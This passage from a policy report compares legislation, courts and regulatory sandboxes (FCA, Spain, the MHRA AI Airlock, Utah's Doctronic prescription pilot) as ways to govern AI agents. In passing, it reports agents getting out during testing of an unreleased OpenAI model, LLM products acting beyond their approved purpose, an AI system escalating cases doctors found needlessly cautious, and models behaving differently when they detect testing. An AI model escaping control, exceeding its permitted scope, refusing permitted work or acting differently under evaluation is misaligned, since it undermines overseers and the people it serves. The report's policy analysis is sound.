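- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A separate provision would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

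Requiring approval for each model would address changing agents directly, because the regulator would examine every new version. But at the average interval between this year's Mythos releases, the regulator would face a new model about every eleven weeks from Anthropic alone. Even METR's specialists struggle to keep up with that pace. The regulator could fall behind and delay safe models, or keep to the schedule by testing less thoroughly.

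A power to block releases would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of noticing that agents were getting out. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, long enough for about seven new versions of Mythos at the 2026 rate.

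### Advance rules and courts on the same measures

The four measures need some adapting for advance rules, because a legislature doesn't produce a first ruling that a higher court can overturn. The table instead uses the first duty to take effect, and then the first duty that officials could enforce. Times for the EU run from the April 2021 proposal, and those for California from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024.

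| Measure | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a first rule | Three years and ten months, to the first bans in February 2025. | One year and eleven months, to January 2026. |
| Time to a rule that officials can enforce throughout the territory | Five years and four months for the rules on general-purpose models. Six years and eight months, or seven years and four months, for high-risk systems if the current dates hold. | One year and eleven months. |
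| Time to settled meaning | Not settled. The guidelines on high-risk systems are still a draft. | Not settled. The exclusion for evaluations is open to argument. |
| Fit with the technology on arrival | Good for tests of models with tools attached. Poor for general-purpose agents whose risk depends on later permissions. | Poor for loss of control that injures nobody. |

The high-risk rules have been slower than the courts. Louis Vuitton's suit against Google took about 77 months to get a ruling from the CJEU, and the first high-risk duties will have taken about 80. The Ninth Circuit ruled on Perplexity's shopping agent in nine months, though its ruling covered only one question in one part of the country.

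Legislators moved faster when responding to a deadline or a scandal. The Omnibus went from proposal to law in just over eight months, about half the average length of a preliminary reference. Its ban on sexualised images applied to the whole EU at once, whereas victims suing one by one would have had to start in their own national courts. But its most important effect was to postpone other duties, so its speed is rather weak evidence that the EU can regulate agents quickly.

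Advance rules look faster when the delay is measured from a product's launch. A company that launches an agent in 2029 will have to follow the EU's high-risk rules from the first day if they apply to the agent, however long the EU took to write them. Courts would still have to wait for a lawsuit before they could rule on it.

Advance rules can also deal with two problems that courts handle badly. The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, power to order a company to keep the data and documents needed for an investigation. The office can therefore preserve evidence before an injured person sues. It can also accept binding promises from a company and reopen the case if the facts behind them change, for instance because the company has switched to a new model. These powers mainly cover systems from the same company or group of companies as the underlying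 model, and AI in very large platforms and search engines. A small firm that builds an agent on someone else's model will usually answer to a national authority.

The record partly supports both Dickinson and his critics on how well rules set in advance fit new technology. SB 53 and the Act's categories of intended use bear out his warning that legislators guess wrongly about it. The code of practice fits agents better, probably because its drafters wrote it in 2025, when agents were already in use, and left the choice of methods open.

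Disputes over the meaning of these rules will still end up in court. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems aren't binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively (Addleshaw Goddard, *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*). The CJEU can also cancel, reduce or increase the AI Office's fines. Suppose a company disputes on 2 December 2027 that its agent is high-risk, and a national court refers the question to the CJEU the same day. At the recent average of 16.9 months, it would answer in about May 2029, eight years after the Commission proposed the Act.

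## Regulatory sandboxes: what evaluations have found

Officials might avoid some of these delays and mistakes by first watching agents in use, which is the purpose of a regulatory sandbox. The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first sandbox in 2015, and by 2021 there were 73 in 57 countries, most of them for financial technology. Researchers have studied their effect on investment fairly closely but know much less about what regulators learn from them.

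### How a sandbox runs

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes how the FCA's scheme worked in its early years. Firms applied with a product and a plan for testing it. The FCA selected firms that offered a genuine innovation, could benefit British consumers and needed the regulator's help. Firms also had to have safeguards for customers and a way to compensate them if something went wrong.

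A case officer then helps the firm design the trial and agree its limits. The FCA gives the firm a restricted authorisation, which lets it serve only a small number of customers. For an agent that makes payments, the limits might be 300 volunteers and £50 per payment. The trial lasts about six months. The firm reports regularly to the FCA during the trial, then submits a final report and leaves the sandbox. Many firms then apply for full authorisation, while others change their business model or agree with the FCA that they don't need authorisation.

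The regulator may respond to its findings by writing guidance, changing how it handles similar applications, or doing nothing. It can also use the trial to test a rule it has not yet adopted. The FCA's *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) describes a group of firms planning to issue stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. The firms tried out the FCA's proposed requirements to show how these would work in practice.

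### Relaxing rules or explaining them

Some sandboxes suspend rules, while others only help firms understand them. Utah's AI programme can suspend rules. Zach Boyd, who runs the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, says the programme accepts products whose legal position is unclear and products that current law forbids. Approved companies get their own temporary rules for one to three years.

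Sandboxes under the EU's AI Act mostly offer advice and supervision. Under Article 57, reproduced in its amended form in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, a company agrees a plan with the national authority and can test its system before putting it on the market. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined for breaching the Act, but it is still liable for any harm the test does to outsiders. Other European schemes may go further. On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed common principles for sandboxes that allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

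An advisory sandbox can show that a rule is hard to apply to an agent, but finding out whether people would be worse off without the rule requires lifting it.

### The evidence on funding

Cornelli and colleagues compared how much money firms raised before and after they entered the FCA's sandbox. The FCA had admitted 118 firms in five groups between 2016 and 2019, and 56 of them had usable data. Because the groups started at different times, they could compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that would join later. Cornelli and colleagues also matched 54 sandbox firms to 158 firms that never joined, by age, industry, location, business status and the chief executive's gender.

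Both comparisons showed an increase of about 15% in the money raised, or roughly $700,000 for an average deal. The chance that a firm raised any money in a given quarter rose by about three percentage points, from an average of 6.1%. The second result is easier to interpret because firms raised nothing in most quarters, and a percentage increase is hard to define when so many starting values are zero. The researchers still found a gain in the money raised when they used other statistical methods.

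Much of the increase came in the first two quarters after entry, when firms were still running their trials. Investors could not yet have seen the final reports, so they seem to have been rewarding admission to the sandbox. The advice probably had some value too, because firms whose chief executives already knew financial law gained less.

*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found that sandbox firms did better than similar firms outside the sandbox, but no better than they had done before entering it. This suggests that the FCA picked stronger firms rather than making them stronger. However, the fundraising comparison used only 38 pairs of firms, so it could easily have missed a 15% gain.

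Hellmann and colleagues also found that after one start-up entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry and they raised more money. They suggest that this may be because firms copy regulatory solutions from each other. For example, the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, which lets the public buy small stakes in companies, agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the regulator to accept the same approach. Such a solution works a little like a precedent, except that nobody has to sue and the regulator can withdraw it more easily. Some of the growth might have happened anyway, because sandbox firms were concentrated in industries that already had about half of the country's high-growth start-ups.

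Supporters often quote much larger effects. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) reports that firms that completed FCA testing received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. That figure leaves out the firms that failed, and the gap between it and 15% is probably mostly due to strong firms being more likely to get in and finish. The institute also reports that the sandbox cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. This is more relevant to pace, but it measures how quickly one firm gets permission, and the law may be no clearer for anyone else.

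The amount of money a firm raises does not measure safety or legal clarity. An app that loses its customers' savings can still attract investors, at least for a while. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledged that the scheme was too new to measure its effects on consumers or financial stability. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the published version of their study, adds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and to patent inventions, but these outcomes are also weak evidence that customers were safe.

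### Europe's AI sandboxes

The AI Act originally required every member state to have an AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) confirms. When negotiators agreed on the delay in May 2026, only one of the 27 states had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). That was presumably Spain's, which closed the following month. But the count depends on what qualifies as a working sandbox, since the Future of Life Institute had described Denmark's as operational a year earlier.

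Spain chose its sandbox participants from 44 applications. They received training on the Act's high-risk duties, adapted their systems and then had their compliance checked. Twelve systems began and eleven finished, according to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). The main product was a set of guides on subjects such as risk management and cybersecurity, which Spain's AI supervisor published six months before the sandbox ended (AESIA, 2025). The closing announcement, *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, 2026), mentions diplomas for the participants but includes no error rates or information on which requirements were hardest to meet.

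The guides may save other companies much legal advice, one of the benefits Kaplow expected from a rule. But they explain duties that the EU has since postponed, and AESIA has to keep revising them as the law and the technical standards change.

### What the British medical regulator learned

The most informative results on AI come from the AI Airlock, a sandbox run by the MHRA, Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator. Its products include software that writes up doctors' notes and a tool that detects genetic eye disease. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products, some of which the regulator studied only through simulations.

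Without active safeguards, products built on language models sometimes began to do things outside their approved purpose. The model's own behaviour was enough to cause this, so counting new releases, as in the comparison with court cases, may miss some changes in a product. Users also tended to check the output less carefully after it had been right many times. That is a problem for any rule that relies on human oversight, including the AI Act's, because checks that work at first may become a formality within a year.

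The Airlock also examined "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer agrees in advance which updates it may make and how it will test them. For example, if a note-taking tool had to complete the same 2,000 test consultations before each update, with no more than a set number of clinically important errors, the regulator would not need to examine every new model from scratch. Such plans could also suit frequently updated agents, but someone has to choose tests that reveal important errors. The report warns that a statistically significant change may make no difference to patients.

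The regulator recommended new guidance on these plans and on how to define a product's purpose. An independent evaluation found that participants liked the Airlock and that their most consistent request was for clear guidance based on its findings. The next phase is funded for three years from April 2026.

### Schemes compared

The table covers four schemes that have published findings. One of them, Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, paired companies using AI with specialist testers. It was a trial of testing methods and suspended no rules.

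| Scheme | Duration | Participants | Effect on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's AI sandbox | About 14 months, to June 2026 | 12 systems, of which 11 finished | Fifteen guides and a checklist tool. A government bill would allow more sandboxes. |
| UK AI Airlock | Two phases of a year each, from April 2024 | Four case studies, then seven products from 51 applications | Recommendations for new guidance |
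| Utah's agreement with Doctronic | 12 months from January 2026 | One company | A temporary exemption for the company |
| Singapore's pilot | About four months in 2025 | 17 companies using AI and 16 testers | Voluntary guidance on testing |

The published findings from these trials describe no change to the permanent, binding rules on AI products. The closest example is the Spanish bill, which is about sandboxes themselves.

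Two other schemes are more ambitious in design. Texas created a sandbox in a law that took effect on 1 January 2026 and allows tests of up to 36 months. A company that started on the first day and used the full period would finish in January 2029. By then, at the 2026 rate, Anthropic would have released about 14 more versions of Mythos. In October 2025 the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would temporarily adjust rules in several industries and could make successful changes permanent. This would connect a trial to a change in the law more directly than the Airlock does.

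### An AI system that renews prescriptions

Hong Kong has a sandbox specifically for AI agents. In *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox*, Cheng (2026) reported in August that 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners would test 36 uses, including fraud prevention and customer service. The announcement describes only planned tests, so any lessons will come later.

The closest thing to published results on an agent comes from Utah. Under an agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), the company Doctronic runs an AI system that renews existing patients' prescriptions for 191 common drugs. The system gathers information from the patient, checks for drug interactions, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

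Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 28% it did not recommend renewal, and doctors agreed with 69% of the escalations they reviewed. They thought the rest were too cautious. If the 69% holds for all the cases it declined, the overall rate of agreement was about 85%:

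72% × 91% + 28% × 69% ≈ 85%

Before the pilot, Doctronic had said that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The two figures measure somewhat different things, but the gap shows why a regulator might want to run its own trial. The published results also include a 97% figure, the share of cases in which at least one of two doctors thought renewal was appropriate. This count is generous because it treats a disagreement between the doctors as a success for the software.

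The evidence also comes from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. Seven months into the 12-month agreement, doctors were still checking the system's decisions. The plan is to check only 10% of cases in the next phase and random samples after that. Utah has therefore learned something about an AI system that advises doctors, but very little yet about one that renews prescriptions alone, which is what it relaxed the rules to allow.

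The trial did at least raise a specific policy question quickly. On 6 May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which considers whether the system should have access to patients' existing health records. A court would probably have reached that question only after a drug had harmed a patient whose records would have ruled it out.

### The case against sandboxes

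A small trial can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a payment agent makes a serious mistake once in every 10,000 payments, and 300 volunteers each make ten payments during the trial. The chance that the regulator sees no mistake at all is

(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 74%

After release, a million payments would produce about a hundred such mistakes. Sandboxes are much better at finding common problems, like the users who gradually stop checking. Combining results from several trials would help find rarer ones, but only if regulators measure the same things. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) proposes shared software for this purpose and reports a visible improvement in the one system its developers tried it on. Article 57 makes sharing harder because the report on a company's trial can become public only if the company agrees. National authorities must, however, publish their annual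 reports or summaries of them.

Companies also choose whether to take part. Those with something to hide will stay away, and those that apply may be better than average, as Hellmann and colleagues found in finance. Regulators can still learn from this sample that a rule is unclear and write guidance, but they can't use it to estimate how often agents in general cause harm. Marcelin also raises the risk that companies in the EU will look for the most lenient national authority.

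Regulators may become too attached to the firms they help. An office that has chosen a company, negotiated its exemption and announced the agreement has a reason to want the trial to succeed. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for Doctronic's pilot to be suspended, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board said it had learned of the partnership only after the system was live. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) defended the pilot the next day, and the state later set up a joint working group with the board. None of this proves favouritism, and the quick reply may only mean that officials had already considered the objections. The department says that an agreement is not an endorsement, but investors in Britain seem to have treated admission to the FCA's sandbox as one. Having someone else judge the results, as Utah now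 plans, is a better safeguard than a disclaimer.

The Regulatory Review reports criticism that Article 57 discourages developers because they must still pay for harm to third parties. Removing that duty would attract more participants, but people who never agreed to the experiment would bear the losses. By Shavell's reasoning, it would also weaken the firm's incentive to take care when the product is least understood. A compensation fund or compulsory insurance would be a better way to help small firms, at least for losses that insurers are willing to cover.

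Finally, an agent may behave differently after release, because its developer may update it, customers may give it new permissions, and criminals will have more reason to attack it. One advantage of a trial with real customers over an isolated test environment is that the model has fewer signs that it is being tested. The Airlock report recommends designing tests around realistic conditions and continuing to monitor products after they go on sale. With that monitoring, a sandbox can be useful even if its early results go out of date.

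### What a sandbox could have shown about Comet

The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity rested on the premise that only the customer's browser contacted Amazon's servers. A supervised trial could easily have checked this. Engineers could have given Perplexity's assistant a few hundred shopping tasks, recorded all the network traffic and listed which computers requested pages from Amazon. The same records would have shown how the browser identified itself, and how often the assistant chose Amazon when the customer hadn't named a shop.

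Getting Comet into a sandbox would have been the difficult part. Nathan Genicot, in a report for the Brussels research institute FARI, suggests that the EU's sandboxes should mainly serve systems with duties under the AI Act, and a shopping agent has few such duties. A state programme like Utah's could have admitted Perplexity, but it couldn't have suspended the CFAA, a federal law, or made Amazon open its store to the experiment. Engineers could have used a mock shop to trace the traffic without Amazon's help, but they would have learned nothing about how Perplexity responded when Amazon tried to block it.

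Even with a complete record, the judges would have had to decide what "access" means, which was the main difficulty in the appeal. An independent record would be more valuable now that Amazon disputes the facts behind the ruling. A test from before Comet's launch could settle what that version did, if Amazon and the court were allowed to see the results. If Perplexity had changed the design since, someone would have to repeat the test.
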